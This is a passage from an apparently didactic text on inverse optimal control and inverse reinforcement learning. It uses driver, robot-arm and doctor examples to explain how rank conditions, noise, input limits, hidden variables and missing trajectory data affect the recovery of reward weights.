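If the weights (1, 1, 0) on x², u² and x·u satisfy the equations, the weights (1, 0.5, 1) also satisfy them when the last costate is lowered by the last recorded position. With three features and one state component, recovering the weights requires the equations to have rank 3, but their rank never exceeds 2 for any segment that stops before the end of the trajectory.

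Observing the final step can distinguish the two sets of weights. Suppose the driver is 0.4 metres from the centre with one move left, and she may finish anywhere. With weights (1, 1, 0) she moves 0.2 metres towards the centre, and with weights (1, 0.5, 1) she moves 0.24. Nothing follows this step, so the last costate is zero. This gives us the missing equation, provided we know that the step is the last one and she does not finish exactly in the centre.

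If she had to finish at a given point, the sum of the product over her whole trip would differ from half the sum of u² by a constant that she can't influence, so the tie would remain even with a complete recording. The same is true if her trip never ends and she settles in the centre.

### A warning that something is missing

If the features are complete and the trajectory is optimal, the rank cannot exceed K + n − 1, so a higher rank means that at least one of these assumptions is false. If a relevant feature is missing, the true weights no longer satisfy the equations. Jin and colleagues point out that the rank is then more likely to reach K + n as the segment grows, which leaves zero as the only solution.

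Suppose the driver prefers to keep half a metre to the right of the centre, away from oncoming traffic, but we assume that she is aiming for the centre. Her true cost is (x − 0.5)² + u². Starting 1.5 metres to the right, she moves to 0.882, then to 0.646 and then to 0.556. The first two moves give

r/q = 0.882/0.382 = 2.31.

The second and third give 0.646/0.146 = 4.43. No single pair of weights fits all three moves, and the recovery matrix has rank 3, which is K + n. Adding x as a feature makes the equations solvable again, because (x − 0.5)² equals x² − x plus a constant.

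With only the first two moves, we would have reported a ratio of 2.31 instead of the true ratio of 1, and we would have had no warning because the rank would have been exactly what the theorem requires. The shortest possible segment always has this weakness, because K + n − 1 equations in K + n unknowns always have a nonzero solution. Testing the features requires at least one more equation than calculating the weights.

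Even a longer segment may not reveal a missing feature, because the candidate features may reproduce its effect along the recorded path, so that the rank stays at its expected value. If the warning does appear, the cause remains uncertain, since a change in the weights halfway through the segment, an error in the dynamics or a mistake by the driver can also make the equations inconsistent. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (2025) tests candidate features differently, using projection onto global minimisers, the trajectories with the lowest possible cost.

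### Methods that assume the whole trajectory

Many methods find weights by guessing them, computing the corresponding optimal trajectory, comparing it with the observed one and trying again. This can be slow because each guess requires solving a control problem. *Inverse Optimal Control for Deterministic Continuous time Nonlinear Systems* avoids this step by putting the observed trajectory directly into the optimality conditions and looking for the weights for which it violates them least.

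Molloy, Ford and Perez also use optimality conditions in *Finite-horizon inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2018). According to Jin and colleagues, this work includes a sufficient condition for recovering the weights from a full trajectory. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) allows noise in the inputs and notes that Molloy and colleagues assume the inputs are known exactly.

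When the trajectory is complete and its end state is free, the last costate is zero. We can then drop the costate columns of the recovery matrix and solve for the weights alone, so the full-trajectory equations are a special case of the segment equations. Doing this with a segment is a mistake because it assumes that nothing after the recording stopped mattered to the agent. For the driver's first two moves, setting the last costate to zero gives a weight ratio of 0.85 from one row of the matrix and 0.62 from the other, but the true ratio is 1.

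Molloy, Ford and Perez (2020), in *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems*, also dropped the need to know where the trajectory ends. They run the costate equation forwards, so the one unknown costate is at the beginning of the recording instead of the end. They can process each step as it arrives without storing the earlier ones. The number of unknowns stays at K + n however long the recording gets, whereas it grows with the length of the trajectory in earlier methods that solve for every costate.

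Running the equation forwards requires inverting A at every step, which is impossible if part of the state has no effect on the next state. Molloy and colleagues acknowledge that this may be restrictive. Jin and colleagues run the equation backwards, so they can always build their matrix. They need A to be invertible only to guarantee that the matrix's rank doesn't fall.

Later, Molloy, Inga Charaja and colleagues, in *Discrete-Time Inverse Optimal Control*, treated whole and truncated sequences as two separate problems.

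### Tests in simulation

Jin and colleagues first tested the recovery matrix on a linear system with two state components, one input and a quadratic cost. The trajectory had a horizon of 50 steps, and the true weights on the two squared state components and the squared input were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. When the recording began at the start of the trajectory, the matrix's rank reached 4 after four steps, the fewest theoretically possible, and the method recovered the weights from then on. It also needed only about four steps when the recording began at step 2 or step 40, and when the agent had no final step.

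For comparison, Jin and colleagues applied a method designed for full trajectories to the same segments. When the recording started at the beginning of the trajectory, the method needed 30 steps to find the correct weights. By then the system had almost settled, so setting the last costate to zero caused little error. When the recording started at step 2 or step 40, the method succeeded only if the recording continued to the end of the trajectory.

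An earlier version of the experiment used 100 steps and true weights of 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169. Methods for full trajectories needed 25 steps to recover these weights if the recording began at the first step and 60 if it began at the third. If it began at step 6, 54 or 84, they converged to the wrong weights, (0.018, −0.382, 0.924), and did not recover the true ones until the recording reached the end. The negative second weight would reward the agent for pushing that component of the state away from zero, which the true weights penalize most heavily. The recovery matrix gave the correct weights after about 20 steps from every starting point.

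The other test used a simulated robot arm with two links, each one metre long, which swung between two positions in 100 steps of a hundredth of a second. The cost was a weighted sum of the squared torque at each joint and the product of the two torques, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Jin and colleagues added random noise to the recorded trajectory and tried almost every starting point. The error in the table is the distance between the estimated and true weight vectors after the best rescaling, divided by the length of the true vector.

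| Standard deviation of the noise | Average share of the trajectory needed | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 8% | 0.0004 |
| 0.0001 | 8.1% | 0.0040 |
| 0.001 | 12.6% | 0.0081 |
| 0.01 | 33.8% | 0.0085 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.0071 |

The method compensated for more noise by using longer segments, which kept the error below 1 per cent. But these averages include only the successful estimates, so they don't measure how often a segment starting at a random point would be good enough.

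Adding irrelevant features had a similar effect. At a noise level of 0.001, the average share of the trajectory needed to recover the weights rose from 12 per cent with the three true features to 46 per cent with twelve candidates, and the error rose from 0.004 to 0.009. A longer list of candidates reduces the risk of leaving out a relevant feature, but it requires more data and makes it more likely that some combination of features will be impossible to separate.

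An earlier version of this test divided a similar one-second swing into 2,000 steps and used two features. As the noise rose across three levels from 0.00001 to 0.001, the average segment grew from 65 to 101 to 289 steps, with errors between 0.001 and 0.002. At the middle noise level, adding four irrelevant features increased the average length from 101 to 414 steps and the error from 0.0017 to 0.0032.

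The minimum length for that arm with two features is three steps, so even with almost no noise the method used more than 20 times the minimum. At 2,000 steps a second the arm barely moves between steps, so successive rows of the matrix are almost the same, and sampling faster adds many equations but little information.

### Rank in noisy data

With noisy data, the rank itself is of little use, because small errors almost always make the columns independent once there are enough rows. The computed rank would be K + n for nearly every long segment, whether or not a feature is missing.

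Jin and colleagues use the singular values of the matrix instead. The smallest measures how close the equations come to having a nonzero solution, and the second smallest measures how close they come to having another, independent one. Their rank index is the second smallest divided by the smallest, so a high value means one solution fits much better than any alternative. Their algorithm adds steps until the index passes a threshold, then finds the best-fitting weights that sum to one.

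The observer has to choose the threshold. For the robot arm, Jin and colleagues used a threshold of 100 in the earlier version of the test and 45 in the later one. In a separate test, higher thresholds led to longer segments and smaller errors, but there was little further improvement beyond about 200. They could measure these errors because they knew the true weights. With real data, we could raise the threshold and check whether the estimate stops changing, although it might settle on the wrong weights if the model is wrong.

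A low index can also have two causes. If both singular values are close to zero, several sets of weights fit and we need a more informative segment. If neither is close to zero, no set of weights fits and more data of the same kind won't help. We should therefore look at the singular values themselves as well as their ratio.

*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) deals with noisy observations of agents that plan over an infinite horizon and discount the future. A consistent method's estimate converges to the true value as the data grow, which is a stronger property than a small error in a simulation.

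### An agent that makes mistakes or plans differently

The noise in these tests affected only the recording, and the simulated arm moved optimally. People do not always carry out their plans exactly. Suppose the driver stops five centimetres short in her first move, then continues optimally from her new position. The formula gives a ratio of 1.43 instead of 1, even with perfect measurements. A segment that starts one step later gives the correct ratio, because her behaviour from there on is optimal. Averaging over many segments might reduce the effect of such slips, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to an agent that makes them.

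A driver who plans differently can mislead us without any slips. Suppose her weights are equal but at each step she considers only the cost of that step. She then always covers half the remaining distance, moving from 1 metre to 0.5 and then to 0.25, and the formula gives

r/q = 0.5/(−0.25 + 0.5) = 2.

A longer recording would give the same answer and no excess rank, because a far-sighted driver with a ratio of 2 moves exactly the same way.

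Engineers often build controllers that behave somewhat like this. A receding-horizon controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first input and then plans again. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the cost of such an agent. In its setting, the input at state x is M·x + b, where the matrix M and the vector b depend on the cost. Together they contain m(n + 1) numbers, so data can determine at most that many parameters. Once we have seen enough different states to work out M and b, further observations add no information about the cost. Including linear terms in the cost can make the parameters easier to identify, according to a remark in the paper.

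### Limits on the inputs

The input equations also fail if the agent reaches a limit. Suppose the driver can't move more than half a metre per step. From one metre away she would like to move 0.618 metres but moves 0.5, and her next move is 0.309. The formula gives a ratio of 0.5/0.191 = 2.62, as though she had moved less because she strongly disliked moving sideways, rather than because of the limit.

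Molloy and colleagues solve this by leaving out the input equation whenever an input is at its limit, while still updating the costate. If we leave out the driver's first move, her next two moves give the correct ratio of 1. However, steps at the limit add no equations, so a driver who always moves as fast as possible would reveal very little about her weights.

*Inverse Optimal Control for Dynamic Systems with Inequality Constraints* (2023) instead keeps such steps and estimates a multiplier for each limit, which measures how strongly the limit constrains the agent. In its tests, the method recovered the cost when upper and lower limits were active, and the multipliers indicated which limits were present and when.

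### Unknown dynamics

We have also assumed that we know the dynamics. This matters most if we infer the inputs from the motion, such as by filming a robot arm and calculating its torques. If we think each unit of input moves the system twice as far as it does, we will infer inputs that are half their true size. In the driver's case, the estimated weight on the input would then be four times too large relative to q, because the cost depends on the square of the input. The recovery matrix would have no excess rank to reveal the error.

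*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) studies the case where both the dynamics and the cost are unknown. The agent's input is −K(t)·x, where K(t) is the gain (not the number of features) and sets how strongly the agent reacts to the state at time t. If the observed trajectories cover enough different states, we can work out K(t) and the matrix A − B·K(t), which governs how the system moves under its controller.

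We can separate the system from the controller only if the gain varies over time. A constant gain shows us only one combination of A and B, which many pairs could produce. When the gain changes as a deadline approaches, it changes the combined matrix only through B, so we can work out B and then A. The result assumes noise-free trajectories over the whole period, so it does not apply directly to a short segment.

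Even with known dynamics, some recent work relies on more complete data than a segment provides. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) recovers quadratic costs from either the gain's full path over a finite period or its values at some points in time. It gives conditions for a unique solution and describes all solutions in several cases where there is more than one. It leaves partial and noisy data to future work.

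### Weights that change during the movement

The recovery matrix uses the same weights for every step in the segment. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) questions whether this is realistic even for reaching with an arm. It assumes that a person's cost function changes during a reach, so it divides the movement into phases, each with its own weights on seven candidate costs.

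If the weights change, a short segment has an advantage over a full trajectory because it is more likely to fall within one phase. In *Inverse Optimal Control for Multiphase Cost Functions*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues use this by sliding a window along the trajectory and adjusting its length as it moves. They estimate the weights in each phase and the points where the weights switch.

This flexibility makes it harder to notice a missing feature. The driver who keeps half a metre to the right of the centre seemed to have a ratio of 2.31 in one pair of moves and 4.43 in the next. If we allow her weights to change, we can mistake this for a growing dislike of moving sideways, when her preferences stayed the same and we left out her preferred position. To tell the two explanations apart, we need windows with more than the minimum number of equations, and phases long enough to contain those windows.

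## What unobserved features do to the recovered weights

The driver who kept half a metre right of centre was fairly easy to deal with because the recording contained her position, x. Once we suspected a feature was missing, we could add x to the list of features. If she had instead been moving over for cyclists the camera didn't show, nothing we could calculate from her recorded position would fully explain her steering.

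If the data contain the state but our list of features lacks a relevant function of it, we can repair the model with the existing data. If the agent saw a variable that nobody recorded, we need more data or further assumptions.

### Features missing from the list

Suppose a driver dislikes both potholes and traffic lights, but our list of features includes only potholes. If roads with more potholes also tend to have more lights, the estimated weight on potholes will include part of her dislike of lights. A map shows where the lights are, so we can add them and estimate the weights again. This works as long as the numbers of potholes and lights don't always rise and fall together.

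Detecting that a feature is missing is harder. If a trajectory is exactly optimal, excess rank in the recovery matrix can indicate a missing feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) instead uses how confident a robot can be that its features explain what a person shows it. In its example, a person guides a robot arm that is moving a cup down to a table. The robot considers only the efficiency of the motion, the cup's closeness to the table and the cup's distance from a laptop. In one demonstration, the person keeps the cup away from their body, and low confidence can reveal that the robot lacks a feature for this.

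A poor fit does not prove that a feature is missing, because a suboptimal demonstration can also fit poorly. The feature list may be incomplete even when the fit is good. In the two-state world, for example, weights on "being in B" and "moving" reproduced the policy of an agent whose reward depended on neither.

Once we know that a feature is missing, we can ask for data about it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person guides the robot from states where the missing feature is strong to states where it is weak, for example from close to the person's body to far away. The robot learns the feature from the raw state and adds it to the reward. In tests with a physical robot arm and a simulated user study, this took less data than learning a whole reward from the raw state, and the result generalised better. But the raw state must contain the relevant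 information, so a robot that can't sense where the person is standing can't learn to keep its distance.

### Erratic doctors or missing blood pressure

In the earlier treatment example, doctors give A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and B to the rest, but the data omit blood pressure. We could conclude either that B's reward is about 1.1 higher for every patient and the doctors choose erratically, with a temperature of 1, or that the doctors always choose the better treatment given each patient's blood pressure.

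These explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose that B is better than A for patients with high blood pressure by much more than 1.1:

| Share of patients who get B | Erratic doctors | Accurate doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Present conditions | 75% | 75% |
| Half of patients have low blood pressure | 75% | 50% |
| B's reward falls by 1.1 | 50% | 75% |

The records could come from accurate doctors responding to changes in their patients, or from erratic doctors responding to a small change in the reward. Both explanations give every record the same probability, so more records of the same kind would not help us choose between them.

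De Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, find the same ambiguity in econometric models of treatment choice. With one observation per person, random choices and choices determined by fixed but unseen characteristics produce the same observable averages.

### How an unrecorded variable shrinks the weights

We can calculate the effect of an unrecorded variable exactly in a simple one-step choice. Suppose the driver takes the main road if

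b·x + d·z + noise > 0.

Here x measures how quick the main road is today compared with usual, and z measures how icy it is. The weights b and d determine how much each matters to her. We measure x and z in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that x, z and the noise are normally distributed. The noise has a mean of zero and is independent of both x and z. We set its standard deviation to 1 to fix the scale of the weights.

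Suppose nobody records the ice, and ice is unrelated to speed. From our point of view, d·z is then simply more noise. The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, and their variances add, so the combined noise has a variance of 1 + d². Dividing the whole inequality by √(1 + d²) brings the noise back to a standard deviation of 1, which gives

P(main road | x) = Φ(b·x/√(1 + d²)),

where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. If we assume the usual noise and ignore the ice, the weight we recover is therefore

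b/√(1 + d²).

If d is √3, the recovered weight is half the true one, however many mornings we observe. The sign of d doesn't matter. If we record several features and ice is unrelated to all of them, all the weights shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them are still correct.

A driver with b = 1 and d = √3 is exactly as likely to take the main road at each x as a driver with b = 0.5 who doesn't care about ice. We therefore can't distinguish strong preferences with a large hidden influence from weak preferences with none. Fixing the standard deviation of the noise settles the scale only if we know how much of the apparent noise comes from variables we didn't record.

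Unobserved features make comparisons between groups unreliable. Suppose the doctors at two hospitals have the same preferences, but only one hospital records blood pressure. The weights we recover for the other hospital will be smaller, as though its doctors cared less about every recorded symptom. The same thing can happen if neither hospital records blood pressure but it varies more among one hospital's patients.

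The smaller weight still gives correct predictions as long as the hidden variation stays the same. With b = 1 and d = √3, the driver takes the main road on 69 per cent of mornings when it is one standard deviation quicker than usual. If the council starts gritting the road so that the ice is always at its average level, the figure rises to 84 per cent, but the recovered weight of 0.5 would still predict 69 per cent.

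### The same effect for a soft-optimal agent

For a soft-optimal agent choosing between two actions, the noise follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one. The statistical method for this case is logistic regression, which medical researchers often use to analyse trials. Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derive an accurate approximation for what happens when the analyst leaves out a normally distributed variable. At a temperature of 1, the recovered weight is about

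b/√(1 + 0.346d²).

With d = √3, we recover about 70 per cent of the true weight. The loss is smaller than before because logistic noise has a variance of about 3.3, so the hidden variable increases the total variance by a smaller proportion. We would recover half the true weight at a d of about 2.9.

Matthews and Badi's work on randomised trials shows that the shrinkage occurs even when the recorded and unrecorded variables are unrelated. Randomisation makes the treatment independent of everything else about the patient, which is enough for an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect in an ordinary linear model. In a logistic model, the estimate still shrinks towards zero, even if the two groups of patients are perfectly balanced.

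In a simulation of two million observations, the true treatment weight was 0.5. Leaving out two other variables, each with a weight of 0.5, lowered the estimated treatment weight to 0.433, and the approximate formula gave 0.446. When the omitted variables had weights of 2, the estimate fell to 0.206 and the formula gave 0.220. The formula also worked well for some variables that were not normally distributed, but was less accurate when their weights were large.

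Matthews and Badi used data on 312 patients from a Mayo Clinic trial of a liver disease treatment to estimate how much omitted variables might matter in practice. Assuming that a model with five baseline measurements was correct, they calculated that leaving out all five would reduce the estimated treatment effect to about three quarters of its true value. Including only the blood bilirubin level would reduce the error to about 7 per cent. If a few variables account for most of the influence of what the agent saw, we may therefore not need to record all of it.

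### How a weight can change sign

Ice and speed may well be related. When the main road is icy, other drivers avoid it, which makes it quicker. Let c be the correlation between x and z. We can then split the ice into a part that x predicts and an independent remainder:

z = c·x + remainder,

where the remainder has a variance of 1 − c². Substituting this into the driver's rule gives

(b + d·c)·x + d·remainder + noise > 0.

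Only the remainder now acts as additional noise, while the predictable part of the ice adds d·c to the weight on speed. The weight we recover is therefore

(b + d·c)/√(1 + d²(1 − c²)).

Suppose b = 1, d = −3 and c = 0.5, so the driver likes a quick road but strongly dislikes ice. The numerator is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the denominator is √7.75, or about 2.78, so the recovered weight is about −0.18. The driver avoids the main road on quick days because those tend to be the icy ones, but we would wrongly conclude that she prefers a slow road.

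The recovered weight depends heavily on the correlation, even though her preferences are the same in every row:

| Correlation between speed and ice | Recovered weight on speed (true weight 1) |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 |
| 0.75 | −0.56 |

At a correlation of −0.5, the recovered weight on speed is nearly right, but only because two errors almost cancel. The driver's dislike of ice inflates this weight, and the unpredictable part of the ice shrinks it.

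If a recovered weight has the wrong sign, it can predict a change in the wrong direction. Suppose the council makes the main road quicker by one standard deviation without changing the ice. On a morning when the road would otherwise have been as quick as usual, the recovered weight predicts that the driver's chance of taking it will fall from 50 to 43 per cent, but it will actually rise to 64 per cent. The prediction fails because a quicker road was a sign of ice before the change, but the council's improvement adds no ice.

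We could not detect the problem from the original choices. The curve Φ(−0.18x) matches the driver's choice frequencies exactly at every value of x, so neither a better algorithm nor a larger sample would improve the fit.

With several recorded features, the ice can also distort the ratios between their weights. Suppose the driver puts a weight of 1 on both speed and scenery, and that scenery is unrelated to speed or ice. The recovered weights are −0.18 for speed and 0.36 for scenery. In general, each feature's weight shifts by d times its coefficient in a prediction of z from all the recorded features together. The weight on a feature uncorrelated with the ice can therefore still shift if that feature is correlated with speed.

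### When the hidden variable also changes the outcome

So far, the ice has affected only how much the driver likes the main road. A hidden variable can also affect the results of the agent's actions, and we will then be wrong about what those results are.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple version of the braking car example. The car in front brakes half the time. The driver behind accelerates when it doesn't brake and holds back when it does, so she always keeps a good distance. If the data omit the braking, she appears to choose each action half the time and keep a good distance either way. Any weight on distance would fit these data, so we can't infer from her choices how much she values it.

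A car that always accelerated would keep a good distance only half the time, but we might still conclude that this policy is as good as the driver's. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* shows that inverse reinforcement learning can settle on this policy, even though it earns half the driver's reward.

Copying the driver's choices wouldn't help, although imitation usually requires less information than recovering a reward. A car that accelerated half the time, at random, would match her recorded behaviour perfectly but still get the distance wrong half the time. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) makes the same point with drone footage that doesn't show the tail light a driver is reacting to.

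Hidden features can also cause severe failures when a reward is learned from people's comparisons of behaviours instead of demonstrations. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) tested this on a robot that feeds a person. The robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward model could observe every feature that the preferences depended on, but only 4 per cent of the time when some of them were hidden. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without seeing those features, so they were needed to learn what the person wanted but not to perform the task.

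The learned reward put too much weight on the relevant features that remained visible. It also gave weight to one of the robot's joint angles and two components of its action, none of which affected the true reward. We would expect this if visible quantities were serving as proxies for hidden ones they correlated with.

### Testing whether history matters

Observing the same agent more than once can help when a hidden variable persists, because the agent's past actions are evidence about the variable's value. Those actions can then improve predictions of its next action, whereas they would add nothing if the data contained the full current state.

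Suppose each patient returns for a second visit with the same recorded symptoms and the same blood pressure. If the doctors are erratic, 37.5 per cent of patients will get a different treatment the second time, since the chance of getting A once and B once is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25. If the doctors are responding accurately to blood pressure, every patient will get the same treatment both times.

There are also cases in between. De Paula and Tamer measure them with an index, ρ, which is the share of the variation in choices that comes from lasting differences between people. If m is the average probability of choosing B, the proportion of people who switch is

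2m(1 − m)(1 − ρ).

Two observations per person are provably enough to determine ρ. For example, if 13.5 per cent of patients switch, ρ is 0.64. This would happen if patients with low blood pressure got B 15 per cent of the time and the others got it 95 per cent of the time.

Repeated choices can also help with the problem of scale. Suppose z is a lasting trait that varies between drivers, such as a bad back that makes the main road unpleasant, rather than ice. When x is zero, 77 per cent of drivers with b = 1 and d = √3 would make the same choice on two mornings, compared with 50 per cent of drivers with b = 0.5 and no hidden influence. Seeing each driver twice therefore lets us distinguish two groups that look identical when we see each driver only once.

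The Markov property requires the current state to contain everything from the past that matters for what comes next. We can test whether the recorded states have this property by comparing what people do in the same recorded state after different histories. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) develops a formal test of the property.

A positive result can have causes other than a variable missing from the data. A doctor might be reluctant to change a treatment once it has started, or the first treatment might alter how well the second one works. *Identification in Some Discrete Choice Models* (2023) studies models that include both lasting personal differences and an effect of the previous choice, a distinction that goes back to James Heckman's work in the 1970s and 1980s. We could add the previous treatment to the recorded state and test whether earlier treatments still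 help predict the current one. But if they do, the reason could be a longer habit, slowly changing preferences or noise that persists from one visit to the next.

A negative result from this test doesn't prove that the data are complete. If blood pressure varied independently from visit to visit, accurate doctors would switch treatments as often as erratic ones. De Paula and Tamer point out that a hidden variable that changes in the right way each time can explain any finite sequence of random choices. Repeated observations rule out only hidden variables that stay the same. The test can't detect the private shocks in the economists' model because those shocks change each time.

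If we make an assumption about how a hidden variable changes over time, we can include it in the model and estimate it together with the weights.

### Measuring how much information might be missing

Benac and colleagues trust the experts, so they measure only how much information would have to be missing and don't try to reconstruct the hidden variable.

Each trajectory n gets a latent factor z_n, which stands in for everything the expert saw and the data omit. It has a single value for the whole trajectory, but this value can be a long list of numbers, so it can represent information that changed along the way. The method looks for a shared reward and a set of latent factors that

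minimise Σ‖z_n‖, subject to mismatch ≤ ζ.

The mismatch is the total difference between the recorded actions and those of an optimal agent who knows z_n, and ζ is the largest mismatch we will accept. If all the latent factors are zero, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. At the other extreme, z_n could list every action in the trajectory, which would reduce the mismatch to zero. The method looks for the smallest latent factors that keep the mismatch within ζ.

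This only makes sense if the scale of z_n is fixed. Suppose the reward contained a term φ·z_n and we also estimated the weight φ. We could make z_n a thousand times smaller and φ a thousand times larger without changing any prediction. The amount of missing information would then appear close to zero, whatever the data.

Benac and colleagues prevent this by adding the latent factor to the reward without an adjustable weight:

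r(s, a) = shared reward + Σ κ_k(s)·z_n(k, a), summed over k,

where s is now only the recorded state. Each κ_k is a bump of fixed height centred somewhere in the space of recorded states, and z_n(k, a) raises or lowers the reward for action a near that bump. The size of z_n is the sum of the absolute values of these numbers, so it directly measures how much we had to change the reward.

The temperature has to stay fixed too. At a temperature of 1, if a doctor generally prefers B by 1.1, the difference between the two rewards must change by 5.7 for her to choose A 99 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.3, which Benac and colleagues use throughout, her general preference would be 0.33 and a change of 1.7 would be enough.

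In practice, the algorithm first fits the shared reward with every latent factor set to zero, which explains as much as possible from the recorded data alone. It then freezes that reward and fits the latent factors to the actions still unexplained, penalizing large factors instead of strictly limiting the mismatch. Freezing the shared reward ensures that any further improvement comes from trajectory-specific information.

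### Results in simulations and intensive care

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and hospital records. In the simplest navigation task, the agent walks to a central square and then goes left or right depending on a hidden variable. In the other two, it makes two such decisions, which depend either on the same hidden variable or on two independent ones.

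The cancer simulator runs for up to 30 months, with a choice each month of whether to give chemotherapy. The hospital records come from 1,684 intensive care admissions of patients with low blood pressure and contain 14 clinical measurements and the time. Doctors could give fluids, a drug to raise blood pressure, both or neither.

The table gives the share of actions each method matched. For the navigation tasks, the share includes only actions in the regions where the hidden variable matters.

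| Data and missing information | Ordinary method | With latent factors | Average size of latent factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two decisions, one hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two decisions, two hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, one weak predictor hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, two variables and time visible | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
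| Cancer, only time visible | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, only time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The improvement in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because each trajectory has its own latent factor and a large enough factor could reproduce any sequence of actions. The size of the factor is more informative. In the navigation tasks, it was about the same for one decision as for two decisions that depended on one hidden variable, but it more than doubled with a second hidden variable. The size therefore increased with the amount of missing information rather than the number of decisions.

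In the cancer simulator, the method's changes to the reward tripled in size as Benac and colleagues hid more of the patient's condition. The changes also showed where information was missing. When time was the only input, they were largest around months 3, 9 and 22, where the ordinary method predicted the treatment poorly.

In the intensive care data, adding measurements that barely predicted the treatment hardly changed the size, but adding all the recorded features reduced it from 13.66 to 5.63. We can't compare these numbers directly with those from the simulators, because the tasks have different lengths, actions and numbers of bumps. We also don't know how much of the remaining 5.63 reflects information the doctors had, such as what they saw at the bedside.

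Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be hard to use when the recorded state has many dimensions, because it would need many more bumps and much more data.

### What if the experts are wrong?

The size of the latent factor measures missing information only if the experts are near-optimal. If the doctors in the treatment example were choosing at random, the method would still find a latent factor for each patient that made the choice look right. The estimated amount of missing information would be the same as for accurate doctors, because the data are the same. Doctors with different preferences would also appear to have information that the data omit, since the method assumes they all share one reward.

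Some mistakes would not make the latent factors larger. Suppose every doctor wrongly believes that B helps patients with a fever, and the data include temperature. The method would attribute their choices to the shared reward in its first phase. A small latent factor therefore means that the recorded data predict the experts' actions well, but those actions may still be wrong.

For the same reason, the method doesn't correct the weights. If nobody recorded the ice, the first phase would give our driver a negative weight on speed, and the second phase would keep that weight fixed. The latent factors could explain her remaining choices perfectly without showing that she likes fast roads.

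It would help to test separately whether the experts make mistakes. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) gives conditions under which this is possible for decision makers such as doctors, judges and managers, and derives a statistical test. In a 2022 version, Rambachan explains that such mistakes are hard to detect because researchers don't know what the decision makers want or what information they have.

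If we did know what the decision makers wanted, we could sometimes show that their choices weren't optimal. *Revealed Information* (2024) starts from a known reward and known prior beliefs, and works out which distributions of actions could be optimal given some information that we can't see. Suppose that a quarter of patients have low blood pressure and need A, the others need B, and either mistake is equally bad. A doctor should then give A only to patients who, given what she knows, have at least a 50 per cent chance of having low blood pressure. At most half of all patients can meet that standard, whatever tests she runs, so if she gives A to 60 per cent of them, her choices can't be optimal.

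But this conclusion depends on the reward. If failing to treat low blood pressure were nine times as bad as giving A unnecessarily, a doctor who knew only the average risk should give A to every patient. In inverse reinforcement learning we don't know the reward, so we often can't tell whether a doctor who gives A to 60 per cent of her patients is making mistakes or is especially worried about missing low blood pressure.

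## Inferring a reward when steps, states or beliefs are hidden

Benac and colleagues measured how much information might be missing without modelling where it came from. If we can model the hidden part of a record, we can allow for it when we fit the weights. Writing Y for what we see and Z for what we don't, we add up the probabilities of every way the hidden part could have gone:

P(Y | w) = Σ P(Y, Z | w), summed over every possible Z.

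When some data Z are hidden, the usual remedy is to look for the reward weights w that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data summed over all possible values of Z. Z might be the missing steps of a journey, the kind of person who made it, or what that person believed.

When a recording stops early, a costate can represent the effect of the unseen future. If the gap is in the middle, we have to sum over the choices that could have filled it. We also need to know what causes the gaps. Suppose drivers choose between a ring road and a main road, and their phones lose signal only on the ring road. A gap then shows that the driver took the ring road, and discarding every trip with a gap would leave only trips on the main road.

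### What a gap can cost

Summing over the hidden part of a trajectory uses all the information in the visible data but adds none. If two sets of weights give complete trajectories the same distribution, they also give the visible parts the same distribution, so missing data can enlarge the identified set but cannot shrink it.

Suppose the driver comes to a fork just as her phone loses its signal. The left road has three potholes and the right road has one. Both take four minutes and lead to the same exit, where the signal returns. At a temperature of 1, her log odds of going left are −2w_J, so watching her at the fork would reveal w_J, her weight on potholes. But her phone's record shows only that the signal dropped at the fork and returned at the exit four minutes later. The probability of that record is P(left) + P(right) = 1 for any w_J, so we learn nothing about w_J from it.

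Now suppose the left road takes three minutes and the right road takes five, so the length of the gap shows which road she took. The left road's reward minus the right road's is 2w_T − 2w_J, so if the gap lasts three minutes on 73 per cent of trips, w_T − w_J = 0.5. We can recover this difference but not the two weights separately. A complete recording wouldn't separate them either, because she makes only one choice in the gap.

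Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the weights, lets us calculate the loss exactly. The log-probability of the complete record splits into two parts:

log P(Y, Z | w) = log P(Y | w) + log P(Z | Y, w).

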